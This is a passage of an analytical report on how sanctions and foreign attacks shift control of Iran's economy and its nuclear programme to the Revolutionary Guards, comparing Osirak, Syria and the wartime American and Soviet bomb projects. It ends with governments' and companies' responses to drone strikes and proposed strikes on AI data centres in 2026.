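If the last column is also roughly what the organisation would earn in a country that had never been under sanctions, then sanctions have made it richer. It would still support a limited deal and oppose only the full opening. If only the factories are listed on the stock exchange, their share price would rise on news of either deal, and an economist might conclude that the whole organisation wanted sanctions to end.

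Modest hidden profits could outweigh the gains from sanctions relief that Draca and colleagues measured. A smuggling business that earned $200 million a year and was expected to last nine years would be worth about $1.8 billion, before allowing for the risk of losing it. But hidden assets could also increase the gains from relief. Draca and colleagues cite an estimate that Setad's property alone was worth $52 billion in 2008. If relief raised the value of that property by 3.5 per cent, Setad would gain another $1.8 billion.

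An officer who keeps the profit from a smuggling route would also lose from sanctions relief, even if the Guards' foundation gained from the rise in share prices.

### Who would collect the gains from relief

The short-lived agreement of June 2026 raised these questions again. Reuters' *US lifts Iran oil sanctions in first major step toward deal* (2026) reports that on June 22 the United States licensed Iranian oil sales for 60 days, after what Washington described as Iranian commitments on shipping through Hormuz and on nuclear inspections. Ya Libnan's *U.S. issues sweeping Iran oil sanctions waivers* (2026) reports that the licence let Iran sell oil in dollars for the first time in more than four decades. It also allowed business with ships and companies that Washington had sanctioned.

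Open sales should remove much of the advantage of smuggling expertise, since the national oil company could then deal with ordinary buyers itself. But the Guards already had the customers and the ships, and the licence may have made some of that network legal. The agreement collapsed in July, too soon to tell which effect mattered more.

The Jerusalem Post's *IRGC business empire benefits from lifted sanctions* (2026), a Reuters story, cites four senior Iranian sources who expected the Guards to capture a large share of the money from sanctions relief. One source called the Guards the real winners of the war. Iranian law requires foreign investors to take a local partner, and in many of the most profitable industries the available partners include companies linked to the Guards. Khatam al-Anbiya alone oversees hundreds of affiliated companies. The Guards had signalled support for the deal.

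The Guards' presence could also keep foreign money away. Jeremy Paner, a former US Treasury sanctions investigator, said that American companies would still face legal risks even if Washington authorised Iranian oil exports. A 2016 American law lets victims of terrorist attacks sue companies that aided the attackers, and the United States still listed the Guards as a terrorist organisation. Jalilvand says that Chinese banks may avoid large Iranian projects because they also do business in dollars.

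Jalilvand argues that Iran's political and economic elite could profit from a limited deal that increased oil exports and released frozen funds. But a far-reaching agreement would expose the Guards' companies to foreign competition, and he thinks they would struggle to stay dominant. Their owners would therefore have little reason to make the concessions such an agreement required.

This depends on whether foreign companies come as competitors or as partners. Suppose a Guards contractor working alone earns 30 from a project, and a foreign company with better technology could make 100 from it. If the law gives the contractor 40 per cent of a joint venture, it earns 40 and should welcome the foreign company. If the foreign company can bid alone, the contractor may earn nothing. The dispute over five power plants in 2016 suggests that the Guards can sometimes force their way into foreign deals,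 which would make an opening less dangerous to them than Jalilvand expects. His argument is also about financial interests, but commanders might accept a bad commercial deal for the sake of security, or reject a good one because they distrust Washington.

### Whether sanctions bring rulers down

A service whose income depends on a ruler's favour could lose that income if the ruler fell. Draca and colleagues cite Marinov (2005), who found that leaders of sanctioned countries are more likely to lose power, and Allen (2008), who linked sanctions to more anti-government activity. In *Intensity of International Sanctions and Internal Conflict*, Farzanegan and Gutmann (2025) describe later studies with similar findings. Grauvogel, Licht and von Soest found that even the threat of sanctions can set off protests, and Liou, Murdie and Peksen linked sanctions to both violent and nonviolent dissent.

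Other researchers find that sanctions make people rally to their government. Farzanegan and Gutmann cite a study which found that comprehensive sanctions made even Iran's moderate opposition view the government more favourably. They also cite surveys in which the share of Iranians expressing pride in their nationality rose from 63 per cent in 2005 to 83 per cent in early 2020. The surveys are weak evidence of rallying, because pride in being Iranian isn't the same as support for the Islamic Republic and the later survey came around the time of the American killing of Qassem Soleimani.

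Farzanegan and Gutmann examined which reaction was stronger in Iran by comparing quarterly ratings of the country's internal risks from 2001 to 2020 with an index of sanctions intensity based on American and British newspaper coverage. When sanctions intensified, the risks of civil disorder and terrorism rose, but the risk of civil war fell. They argue that hardship is enough to bring people into the streets, while a civil war needs a large organised opposition, which is harder to build when many people are rallying to the government. They conclude that harsher sanctions are unlikely to bring about violent regime change in a stable autocracy with a strong capacity for repression.

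These are ratings of risk, not counts of protesters or arrests. But a government that faces more disorder and little danger of collapse has a strong reason to spend on police and militias. Farzanegan expects the security effect to be stronger in such a case, particularly if sanctions also damage the informal economy that poorer people depend on. As this would suggest, the protests that began over the economy in December 2025 ended with thousands of people dead and the government still in place.

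Sanctions can also lead governments to restrict people who would rather leave than protest. Farzanegan and Gutmann cite research showing that sanctions increase emigration, especially from countries with little freedom of expression, and that sanctioned governments tend to add restrictions on migration. It isn't clear that these restrictions keep many people in. Emigration puts pressure on a government by removing workers and taxpayers, but it also removes some people who would have joined its opponents.

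The type of regime probably explains some of the disagreement. A finding about the average leader combines dictators with presidents who can lose an election. Among dictators, sanctions seem more dangerous to monarchs and personalist rulers, as *Dealing with Tyranny* argues. A party or army that can replace the ruler may survive his fall or even cause it. Ali Khamenei stayed in office through nearly 37 years of sanctions, and the Guards kept their power after his death.

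## Who controlled nuclear programmes after foreign attacks

After a foreign attack on a nuclear site, a government has practical reasons to give soldiers or secret police more authority over the programme. The surviving buildings need air defences, an informant may have told the attacker where the targets were, and any new work has to stay hidden. But a government that wants a bomb might give the same people more authority without an attack. To judge whether the attack made a difference, we have to compare who guarded, vetted, directed and owned each programme before and after it, and then look at programmes that nobody attacked.

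The Belfer Center's *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, a 2011 policy brief by Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, counts only three targeted attacks up to then: Allied sabotage of a heavy water plant in occupied Norway in 1942–43, Israel's bombing of Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, and its bombing of a suspected reactor in Syria in 2007. Iraq is the most useful case because its programme continued for a decade after the attack and many of its scientists later talked to inspectors and historians.

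### Iraq's programme before the bombing

In the 1970s, the Iraqi Atomic Energy Commission, a civilian body, ran Iraq's nuclear programme. Its main project was Osirak, a research reactor that Iraq ordered from France in 1976. According to the Arms Control Association's *Osirak and Its Lessons for Iran Policy*, Iraq agreed that French personnel would manage the reactor until 1989 and that France could withhold fuel if it saw evidence of misuse. Iraq also accepted regular visits by inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog.

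Saddam Hussein privately told aides between 1978 and 1981 that he needed nuclear weapons. The Osirak reactor was a poor way to get them. Iraqi scientists estimated that it could make at most 2 kilograms of plutonium a year, and even a very sophisticated bomb needs about 5. The political scientist Dan Reiter adds in *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq* that diverting enough for one bomb would have taken some 1,200 movements of radioactive rods, with French technicians on site every day.

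Saddam could already remove anyone he distrusted from the programme. In 1979 and 1980 he had two senior scientists arrested, one over alleged links to a banned party and the other, Jafar Dhia Jafar, for complaining about the first arrest. This brutal vetting did not direct the scientists' work. Braut-Hegghammer, who interviewed Jafar and other scientists after 2003, found that the programme before the bombing was "both directionless and disorganized".

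Iraq's civilian commission remained in charge of the nuclear programme through two years of attacks by the country's enemies. Explosions in France damaged the core of the Osirak reactor in April 1979, assassins killed three scientists working on the project, and Iranian aircraft raided the site in September 1980. Iraq responded to the raid by keeping IAEA inspectors out for a few months, though some French technicians stayed.

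### A secret office under a released prisoner

Israeli aircraft destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor on June 7, 1981, before it began operating. That September, Saddam freed Jafar and brought him back to the nuclear programme, which Jafar eventually ran. Iraq decided to enrich uranium late that year, according to *Iraq's Programs to Make Highly Enriched Uranium and Plutonium for Nuclear Weapons* (Albright, 1997), a study by a former nuclear inspector. Enrichment raises the share of the isotope uranium-235, and highly enriched uranium can fuel a bomb. Iraq created an Office of Studies and Development for this work and put Jafar in charge.

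The move to enrichment changed who could see the programme, because Osirak had come with French technicians and Iraq could develop enrichment without them. Jafar persuaded Saddam to stay in the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty so that IAEA inspectors would confirm that Osirak was in ruins while the secret work continued elsewhere. Reiter reports that the KGB, the Soviet security service, taught the Iraqis to disperse their buildings and disguise them from reconnaissance. Iraqi officials later told the IAEA that they had also studied putting reactors underground to protect them from air attack, but had given up because of the cost.

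It changed much less about who chose the work. *Why Saddam and Gaddafi Failed to get the Bomb* (Braut-Hegghammer, 2016) describes scientists managing the programme most of the time without interference from Saddam, who knew nothing about nuclear science and heard only what they chose to tell him. It is less clear who guarded the new sites.

### Hussein Kamel's takeover

In 1985, the leading scientists promised Saddam a major breakthrough by 1990, without saying what it would be. By 1987 they knew they would miss the deadline. That August, Saddam moved one research group out of the commission and put it under his son-in-law, Hussein Kamel. Inspectors mostly attributed the move to a feud between Jafar and the group's leader, Mahdi Obeidi. But Khidhir Hamza, a senior official in the programme, said Obeidi had boasted to Kamel of results he then couldn't produce, and blamed Jafar for the failure.

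Kamel gained nearly all of the rest in late 1988, as head of the new Ministry of Industry and Military Industrialization. In Braut-Hegghammer's account, when the scientists could no longer hide the delays, they blamed an agency that Kamel ran, and Saddam responded by putting Kamel in charge of them. Jafar stayed on as Kamel's deputy minister.

| | Early 1981 | From late 1981 | From late 1988 |
|---|---|---|---|
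| Vetting staff and information | Saddam's government, with foreigners watching the reactor | Saddam's government, with no foreigners watching the secret work | No known change |
| Directing the work | Civilian commission, with little political direction | Jafar's secret office within the commission | Kamel's ministry, with Jafar as deputy minister |
| Owning the programme | Civilian commission | Civilian commission | Kamel's ministry |

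The military-industrial takeover came six to seven years after the bombing, and its immediate cause was failure to deliver. The work was also changing. In 1987, Iraq hired a Yugoslav company to build its first production plant for enriched uranium, and in 1988, by its own account, it formally decided to build nuclear weapons. The programme now needed factories and imported equipment, and Kamel's organisation already bought arms and missile technology abroad. Albright says contacts from those purchases led Obeidi's group to the German experts who made the group's later progress possible.

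Kamel could therefore have taken over even if Israel had never bombed Osirak. The bombing may still have contributed indirectly, since without it Iraq might not have had a large enrichment programme to transfer in 1988.

### How much the programme grew

Reiter reports that the programme grew from 400 scientists and $400 million before the attack to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion after it. But his sources are Jafar's memoirs and a television interview with Hamza, whose reliability many people have questioned. Kamel called Hamza a "professional liar" after defecting to Jordan in 1995. Albright, who had once co-written an article with Hamza, concluded that he had begun to exaggerate, but former American officials defended him.

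Other evidence supports the staff figure better than the money figure. The CIA told Congress in 1993 that Iraq probably still had more than 7,000 nuclear scientists and technicians. The journalist Bob Woodward, quoted in +972 Magazine's *Don't believe Bibi*, puts the covert programme's staff at 5,000. Both numbers are far above the 400 counted before the attack, though part of the increase may come from including technicians only in the later counts.

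Albright puts the cost of the enrichment programme, which covered at least five methods, at more than $1 billion. The $10 billion figure may include much more than enrichment, or cover more years, but it is hard to see what would explain a nearly tenfold difference. The programme clearly grew a great deal, but the exact multiples are doubtful.

### Did the attack start the weapons programme or hasten it?

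Ten weeks after Israel bombed Iraq's nuclear reactor in 1981, US State Department analysts wrote that the raid had temporarily set Iraq back but might have increased its interest in eventually acquiring nuclear weapons. The Independent's *Israel's 1981 bombing of Iraq nuclear reactor may have fuelled Saddam's nuclear* (2021) credits them with predicting that Iraq would spend years evading inspectors. Researchers with access to Iraqi scientists have since disagreed about how much of that effort the attack caused.

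*Revisiting Osirak* (Braut-Hegghammer, 2011) makes the strongest claim, concluding that the attack triggered a covert weapons programme that had not existed before. Jafar similarly told inspectors that Iraq could not have carried out the enrichment programme without the attack. He was well placed to know, but he also had reasons to say so, since Iraq has always denied that it meant to use Osirak for a bomb and blaming Israel for what followed suited its case.

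Reiter thinks the attack led Iraq to begin its secret effort sooner, and pursue it harder, than it otherwise would have. But he considers it an exaggeration to say that the weapons programme began only after the attack. Saddam's private remarks support him, as does Albright's finding that Iraqi scientists were already evaluating enrichment methods before June 1981. Hamza said that Saddam had ordered a bomb in December 1979, but Hamza's testimony is disputed.

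Some of this disagreement is about what counts as a programme. A ruler can want a bomb, and have scientists reading about enrichment, without an office, a budget or a plan. Iraq's leadership already wanted a bomb before the attack, and it organised the effort to build one soon afterwards. An order dated before June 1981 to enrich uranium in secret would settle the disagreement in Reiter's favour.

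An American investigation into Iraq's weapons, quoted in Arms Control Wonk's *Osirak Revisited* (2005), attributes Iraq's turn to clandestine enrichment both to the bombing and to Iraq's failure to replace the reactor. France also had a part in this, because if it had agreed to rebuild Osirak, French technicians would probably have returned. The war with Iran also gave Saddam a reason to want better weapons, regardless of what Israel did.

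Iraq's nuclear programme grew after the bombing of Osirak, but scholars disagree about whether the bombing set back its pursuit of a weapon. Jeremy Tamsett argued that the bombing worked because it forced Iraq onto the harder enrichment route and Iraq had no bomb by 1991. Reiter replies that inspectors would have stopped Iraq from making plutonium at Osirak, and that its scientists had not solved the problems of bomb design in any case. Braut-Hegghammer accepts that enrichment was harder and slower, but judges that Iraq was on the threshold of a weapons capability a decade later. *The Israel–Iran War*, from the BESA Center, an Israeli think tank, instead counts Iraq among the countries that never successfully restarted their programmes.

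### Syria after 2007

In September 2007, Israeli aircraft destroyed a building at al-Kibar in eastern Syria. The IAEA concluded in 2011 that it was very likely a nuclear reactor, which Syria denied. Syria is not known to have revived the project, so the case provides no evidence about who controls a programme after an attack. It is also unclear who directed the project before the attack, because Syria had never declared it to inspectors.

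Security services can take over a bombed nuclear programme only if the government decides to rebuild it. North Koreans had engineered Syria's reactor, and the Arms Control Association concludes from this case that bombing can end a nuclear effort if the country lacks the scientific capacity to rebuild. That seems likely, but from 2011 the Syrian government was also fighting a civil war, which would have made a second attempt very difficult even with better scientists. In her Belfer Center brief, Braut-Hegghammer suggests that countries with little nuclear infrastructure may find rebuilding too costly. Countries that have mastered the whole process have already invested money in it and have elites with an interest in restoring it.

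### Military control without an attack

The United States moved its atomic bomb project from civilian to Army control in 1942, although no one had attacked the project. Until then, a civilian agency, the Office of Scientific Research and Development, had run the research through contracts with universities. Its leaders concluded that a bomb was possible but would require enormous factories, which the agency could not build. President Franklin Roosevelt approved a role for the Army's engineers in June. They set up the Manhattan District in August, and Leslie Groves, who had overseen the construction of the Pentagon, took command in September. By mid-1943 the Army had taken over the research contracts as well.

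The Army directed the Manhattan Project, guarded its sites and vetted its staff. It controlled the budget of about $2 billion, and the government owned the plants. Civilians still did most of the technical work. The physicist Robert Oppenheimer ran the Los Alamos laboratory, the University of California employed its scientists, and companies such as DuPont built and operated factories. An army can therefore control a nuclear programme almost completely without enlisting its scientists.

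In the Soviet Union, the secret police took the lead. Physicists under Igor Kurchatov had run a small nuclear project in an Academy of Sciences laboratory since 1943. On August 20, 1945, two weeks after the United States bombed Hiroshima, the government created a committee with sweeping powers over the project and put Lavrentiy Beria, the head of the secret police, in charge. Kurchatov remained the scientific leader, while Beria's organisation supplied guards and informers, as well as prisoners to build the sites. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

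Both countries faced foreign threats. Americans were at war and feared a German bomb, and Soviet leaders had just seen what an American one could do. So these cases can't show how a bomb project would develop in a country that felt safe. But they do show that control of a programme can shift without an attack on it. Once a government wants a weapon and the work becomes too large for laboratories, it may turn to whichever organisation can build factories and keep secrets.

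In Germany, by contrast, the army handed most of its nuclear research to a civilian council in 1942, because it didn't expect a bomb in time to affect the war. Later Allied attacks on the Norwegian plant that supplied the project did not lead the army to take the research back. Iraq's transfer of its programme to Kamel looks more like the American case, since it came just as Iraq was starting to build production plants. But Kamel took over a programme that had fallen behind, whereas scientists thought the American project was ready to expand when Groves took charge.

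Military control can also end. In January 1947, the US Army handed the American nuclear programme to a new civilian Atomic Energy Commission, which continued to make bombs.

### How the Guards came to protect Iran's nuclear sites

Iran's enrichment plants belong to a civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Organization of Iran. But military bodies had a role in weapons research long before the recent strikes. The IAEA concluded in 2015 that Iran had run a coordinated effort relevant to building a bomb until 2003. Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, who led that effort, worked for the defence ministry and was an officer in the Revolutionary Guards. So the work was already under military direction when assassins killed him in November 2020.

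Sabotage gave the Guards a larger role in protecting the civilian plants. After an explosion hit the power supply of the Natanz enrichment plant, the Guards and the civilian government's intelligence ministry blamed each other for the lapse, according to *Nuclear Corps Command is a step towards further secrecy in the Iran*, an opinion piece in Atalayar. This suggests both already had some responsibility for security there. The article also quotes Mohsen Rezaei, now the secretary of the Supreme National Security Council, calling for a "security cleansing" of the country.

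In March 2022, the Guards disclosed that they had formed a command to protect nuclear facilities. The Media Line's *Iran's Revolutionary Guard Forms 'Command Center' To Protect Nuclear Facilities* reports that the command and the Guards' intelligence organisation said at the same time that they had arrested a team recruited by Israel to sabotage the underground plant at Fordow. *Iran forms special security unit to protect nuclear scientists, facilities* (Kleiman, 2022) adds that the new command would answer to the Guards' intelligence arm and protect important people as well as buildings.

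Guarding scientists makes it easier for a security service to start vetting them. Bodyguards need to know where a scientist lives, whom he meets and when he travels. If their commander decides that a conference in Vienna is too dangerous, the scientist stays at home. An intelligence service that is also looking for informers can have a scientist removed on suspicion alone. The Guards may have gained this influence after 2022, but the announcements show only that they were responsible for protection.

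Iran's security services did not protect its nuclear scientists well. Israel killed some of them in its June 2025 attacks, and the Institute for the Study of War's *Iran Update, June 27, 2025* (2025) judges that the killings reduced the knowledge available for rebuilding. This kind of failure could lead a government to turn to other protectors or to give the existing ones more power. The loss of senior scientists might also leave fewer civilians with the standing to argue with a security officer. There is no public evidence of how either the security failure or the loss of scientists affected who held power inside the programme.

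### Who decides what inspectors can see

The strikes had a more visible effect on inspections. *Iran Update, June 26, 2025* (Institute for the Study of War, 2025) reports that Iran's Guardian Council approved a law that day suspending cooperation with the IAEA. Under the law, future inspections needed approval from the Supreme National Security Council, a body of civilian and military leaders. This took an important decision about information away from the civilian nuclear agency. Rezaei, a former Guards commander, now has a leading voice in that decision through his post, although the council isn't part of the Guards.

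Iran agreed a new framework for cooperation with the IAEA in September 2025, but inspectors still have not returned to the bombed sites. Murphy (2026) reports in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear* that, as of November 2026, the only inspections in the latest quarter had been at the undamaged Bushehr power station. The war that began in February 2026 brought further strikes on nuclear facilities, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*.

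One of the missing sites is an enrichment plant at Isfahan. Iran declared it on June 12, 2025, and inspectors planned to visit the next day, but Israel began bombing that day. The IAEA does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). The IAEA's director estimates that a little over 200 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent lies underground at Isfahan, according to the Arms Control Association's *The U.S. War on Iran*. If enriched further, it would be enough for about five warheads.

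Iraq and Iran both reduced what inspectors could learn after an attack. Saddam let inspectors keep visiting the declared sites while he built new ones they didn't know about, whereas Iran has kept inspectors out of sites they already know about.

### Who directs the work in Iran now

Civilians still spoke for Iran's nuclear programme, and apparently handled its material, for some time after it came under threat. In April 2025, Mohammad Eslami, the head of the Atomic Energy Organization, described measures to fortify nuclear sites, according to Iran International's *Iran nuclear chief says facilities safe in face of military threats* (2025). He was speaking at an event honouring the Guards, which suggests that his organisation and the Guards were close, but not which of them had more control. AFP (2025) reported that, three months after the June strikes, Foreign Minister Abbas Araghchi said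 the enriched uranium was under rubble and Eslami's organisation was assessing its condition.

The Guards' political power has grown a great deal since then, as their part in choosing the new supreme leader showed. In *'They are calling the shots'* (Stephen N R, 2026), the head of the CIA suggests that the Guards hold the real power in Iran and could remove Mojtaba Khamenei. If so, they could presumably take over the nuclear programme or veto a decision to give it up. But their power over the state as a whole doesn't establish whether Guards officers now set the programme's technical goals or the civilian agency still does so behind a Guards perimeter.

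Physical custody of the uranium may matter more than formal authority over it. If the tunnels at Isfahan are intact, whoever controls the entrances can decide whether anyone recovers the uranium, even if the civilian agency still formally owns it. The IAEA is supposed to verify the stockpile every month, according to JNS's *IAEA 'can't provide any information' on Tehran's enriched uranium*, so inspectors would normally notice if it left the civilian agency's sites. With no inspectors there, the Guards could already have taken some of it without outsiders knowing.

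## How governments and companies have responded to threats against AI infrastructure

Until 2026, the main foreign threats to AI projects were theft and cyberattack. On March 1 of that year, the day after the United States and Israel attacked Iran, Iranian drones damaged three data centres, which house the computers that AI systems run on. As with nuclear programmes, the question is whether such threats lead soldiers or security services to guard the sites, vet the staff, direct the work or own the programme. The table places the main responses since 2025 on that scale and includes some military involvement that had other causes.

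| Measure | Who acts | Highest level of military or security-service control | Did a foreign threat cause it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon sends customers to other regions | Company | None | Yes |
| The United Arab Emirates considers underground data centres | Host government | None | Yes |
| OpenAI restricts staff access to secrets | Company | None, since managers do the vetting | Partly |
| Bills for a US AI regulator | Members of Congress | None | Mostly not |
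| Travel limits on Chinese AI researchers | Chinese authorities | Vetting, if security officers decide | Partly |
| US Air Force offers land to data centre developers | Military | Guarding | No |
| Pentagon demands wider use of Anthropic's AI | Military | None, despite threats of compulsion | Not directly |

### Iran's attacks on Amazon's data centres

The three damaged sites belonged to Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business. Drones directly struck two sites in the United Arab Emirates (UAE), and another drone landed near the third, in Bahrain, according to Amazon's account in Fortune (2026). Brookings reports that fire suppression systems then caused water damage.

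AWS divides each of its regions into "availability zones" with separate buildings and power, so that customers who keep copies in more than one zone can survive the loss of any one. Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers in the UAE* reports that the strikes knocked out two of the UAE region's three zones. The disrupted services included banking, payments and food delivery, according to *Iran struck AWS facilities in Bahrain and the UAE*, so these sites are only a rough substitute for a laboratory that trains advanced AI.

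Early in the war, the Revolutionary Guards published a list of 29 technology sites they planned to attack, including some owned by Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, according to CNN's *AI data centers have become sitting ducks in the Iran war* (2026). On July 21 they hit Amazon's Bahrain site again. TechSpot's *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* (2026) reports their claim that they used cruise missiles. By early August, Iran and the United States had between them attacked at least five data centres, one of which was Iranian. CNN dates the first Bahrain attack to April 30, but Amazon had reported damage there by March 2.

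Iranian state media said the Guards chose the Bahrain site because it supported American military and intelligence work. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle share a $9 billion Pentagon cloud contract. Responsible Statecraft's *Why Gulf data centers became deliberate targets in Iran War* (2026) argues that Washington's military use of Gulf data centres made them targets. If so, military involvement came before the attacks and helped provoke them. But RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure* suggests that another motive may have been to damage the Gulf states' reputation as a safe place to invest. Iran could arguably have done that by hitting any foreign company's data centre, whether or not the military used it.

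### What Amazon and the Gulf states did next

Amazon mostly responded by moving the work elsewhere. Hindustan Times' *Amazon's AWS unable to restore Bahrain cloud facility, one UAE data zone* (2026) reports that in mid-September Amazon still could not restore its Bahrain facility or one of the UAE zones, and its customers had to shift to other regions. Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers* reports that Amazon gave no recovery date.

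A bank in Dubai whose local data centre is threatened can run the same software from one in India. Iraq's nuclear scientists could not move their work abroad in this way, because a government that wants to enrich uranium in secret needs a plant on its own territory. Moving AI computing is harder for a government that insists on keeping it at home, and for the largest training projects, which need more chips and electricity than most places can spare.

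Insurance gives companies another reason to leave. CNN reports that the cost of insuring data centres is rising steeply and that some insurers won't accept certain risks. For example, a $2 billion data centre with a 3 per cent chance of being destroyed each year has an expected loss of $60 million a year. In a country where the chance is 0.1 per cent, the expected loss is $2 million, so the first site would have to be $58 million a year cheaper to run to justify the extra risk. Cheap land and energy drew technology companies to the Gulf, but might not be enough to keep them there at that level of danger.

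Companies can do little to protect buildings as large as data centres from bombs and drones. The UAE has considered putting data centres underground, which would make them harder to hit without changing who runs them. Companies can hire guards, but they can't operate their own missile batteries, so for air defence they have to rely on the host country's armed forces or their allies.

That would give the military a role in guarding data centres, which is the lowest of the four levels. Gulf air defences were already trying to stop Iranian drones and missiles on March 1, when these drones got through. There is little public evidence that any government has since assigned air defences to particular data centres, and none that soldiers took over running them. Amazon still owned its damaged sites and decided what to tell its customers. The US military, which used AWS to run an unclassified version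 of Anthropic's AI model Claude, did not say whether the March attacks had affected its operations.

The attacks could reduce military involvement in commercial data centres. Defense.info argues that housing military and commercial work together has become a liability. If the Pentagon moved its work into separate buildings, it would have more control over a small part of the country's computing, and an enemy would have less reason to attack the rest.

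### A proposal to plan for strikes on Chinese data centres

In August 2026, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, published a report on how the United States might respond if China were about to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches human performance on a wide variety of tasks. Its author, Jacob Stokes, was a national security official in the Obama administration.

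CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) recommends that officials rehearse under what conditions and how the United States might intervene to keep China from building AGI. It also advises Washington to prepare to reverse engineer or steal the technology if China gets it first, and to open diplomatic channels with China about AI. The report assumes that AGI is imminent or already exists and examines what would follow, without predicting when it will arrive. It also finds that AGI is not yet the guiding aim of China's AI community the way it is in Silicon Valley.

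The possible interventions range from diplomacy and espionage to cyberattack and bombing. Wilkins (2026), in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, quotes a passage on sabotaging a rival's AGI through physical infiltration or cyberattack. Stokes suggests such sabotage might not provoke large-scale retaliation. Military strikes would target the data centres that train and run the Chinese system, possibly before it was finished. But Stokes calls strikes the most dangerous option and the most likely to lead to war, according to *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps d'envisager*.

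The report recommends that the government study strikes on data centres, but not that it carry them out. At an online event in early September, Stokes said that the Defense Department and the National Security Agency should start working out what intelligence they would need to justify extreme measures. William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, replied that bombing data centres because of what China might later do with them would be extremely reckless, since it could start a war between two nuclear powers.

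If Washington adopted these ideas, its military and intelligence agencies would spend more effort watching Chinese AI and preparing to attack it. That alone would not give them control of American AI, but stealing a Chinese system might, because the agency that stole it could decide which American company received it and on what terms. Beria had this kind of leverage over Soviet physicists because his organisation controlled their access to stolen American bomb designs.

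### How China responded

China's government does not appear to have responded officially to the CNAS report. The best-known reply came from Hu Xijin, a former editor of the state-run newspaper Global Times, who said he was writing as a private citizen. On the Chinese news site ifeng.com, Hu argued that China should treat a strike on its data centres as a declaration of war and retaliate against American bases and data centres in the Asia-Pacific, as well as targets in the United States. He also called for China to have more than 1,000 usable nuclear warheads as soon as possible.

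Hu's proposals would give China's armed forces more weapons but would not put officers in charge of the country's AI laboratories. The proposals are weak evidence of what the government would do, since Hu notes that officials do not discuss such scenarios in public. A commentary on the Chinese-language site 华侨网 also condemns the report but acknowledges that a think tank's ideas are not American policy.

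On August 27, the day CNAS published its report, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Lin Jian accused the United States of hacking China's critical infrastructure to prepare for large-scale sabotage. He cited an attack on the country's National Time Service Center, according to Legal Daily. He was responding to American accusations of Chinese hacking, not to Stokes, but his remarks show that Beijing was already accusing Washington of planning sabotage before the debate over Stokes's proposals began.

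The US and China planned to hold their first formal dialogue on AI safety in mid-September, before a meeting between Presidents Trump and Xi, according to Reuters reporting cited in 蕃新聞's *美智庫竟把「轟炸中國AI資料中心」列入選項 胡錫進警告：真打就反擊美本土* (2026), a Taiwanese news report.

### Protective measures in the United States

American concern about foreign attacks on AI companies predates the war with Iran. Perrigo's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* describes a 2025 report that warned that leading US data centres were vulnerable to spying and cheap sabotage. The report's authors said it had circulated inside the White House.

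Companies have handled much of their own protection. The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that OpenAI had limited which employees could see its most sensitive projects and moved some of its technology onto computers with no internet connection. The company had become more worried about espionage, including from China. Security officers do this kind of vetting in a state weapons programme, but at OpenAI the company's managers decided who got access. OpenAI's board also includes Paul Nakasone, a former head of the National Security Agency, who has influence there but no longer commands anyone in the military.

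Some propose that governments give data centres greater protection by designating them as critical infrastructure, as Britain did in September 2024. The United States has 16 critical infrastructure sectors, including information technology and communications, but none specifically for data centres. The Department of Homeland Security, a civilian department, coordinates protection of these sectors nationally. The work is mostly sharing warnings and advice with private owners, so a new designation would probably bring data centres more government help without giving soldiers authority over them.

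American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026) argues that data centres should be treated as strategic assets. Government agencies and industries such as banking and healthcare increasingly rely on AI to manage complex work, so an attack on a data centre could interrupt many services at once. In *Data Center Warfare*, Vogt and Kollars (2026) expect the biggest AI campuses to become high-value targets and think new data centre hubs could change military planning, particularly in the Indo-Pacific. That could bring more air defences to these sites and so give the military a larger role in guarding them.

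The Trump administration's AI Action Plan, published in July 2025, went a little further by recommending that the Pentagon make agreements with cloud companies for priority access to computing in a national emergency. If the Pentagon claimed 30,000 of a company's 100,000 AI chips during a war, the company would still own them but would have to delay some of its own projects. The armed forces would then affect what the company could build without instructing its researchers. The plan presented these agreements as preparation for a major conflict, and it came out well before Iran's attacks on data centres.

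Congress has so far looked to civilian officials to regulate advanced AI. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, 2026) describes three proposals that would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. One would also place government evaluators inside AI companies. The proposals mainly address dangers from the technology itself rather than foreign attack. They would give the government much more power over AI companies but would not increase the military's control.

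According to The Washington Times (2026), Senator Tom Cotton, who chairs the Senate intelligence committee, asked the Justice Department in June 2026 to investigate reports that a Chinese-led network was trying to turn Americans against data centres.

### Travel limits on Chinese researchers

China's controls on people come closer to the second level. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that Chinese authorities were telling leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States. Those who went anyway had to report their plans before leaving and say whom they had met after returning. The authorities feared that travellers might reveal secrets or that Washington might have them detained as bargaining chips, as many Chinese believe happened to a Huawei executive arrested in Canada in 2018. The Information, a technology news site, then reported that the AI company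 DeepSeek had taken some employees' passports.

Protecting China's AI researchers is hard to separate from vetting them, as with Iran's nuclear scientists. But China feared arrests or the loss of secrets rather than a military attack. It also had a commercial reason to limit their travel, because researchers who go abroad may take jobs with foreign competitors.

It isn't clear how large a role the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency, played in the travel advice. The ministry investigates foreign spying and regularly warns citizens about it. A revised counter-espionage law, in force since July 2023, broadened the definition of spying to cover more kinds of documents and data, which gives the ministry more grounds to investigate a researcher's foreign contacts. If the ministry's officers decide who may travel, a security service is vetting AI staff. The reports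 do not suggest that the ministry sets DeepSeek's research goals, and it is separate from the armed forces.

### Military involvement with other causes

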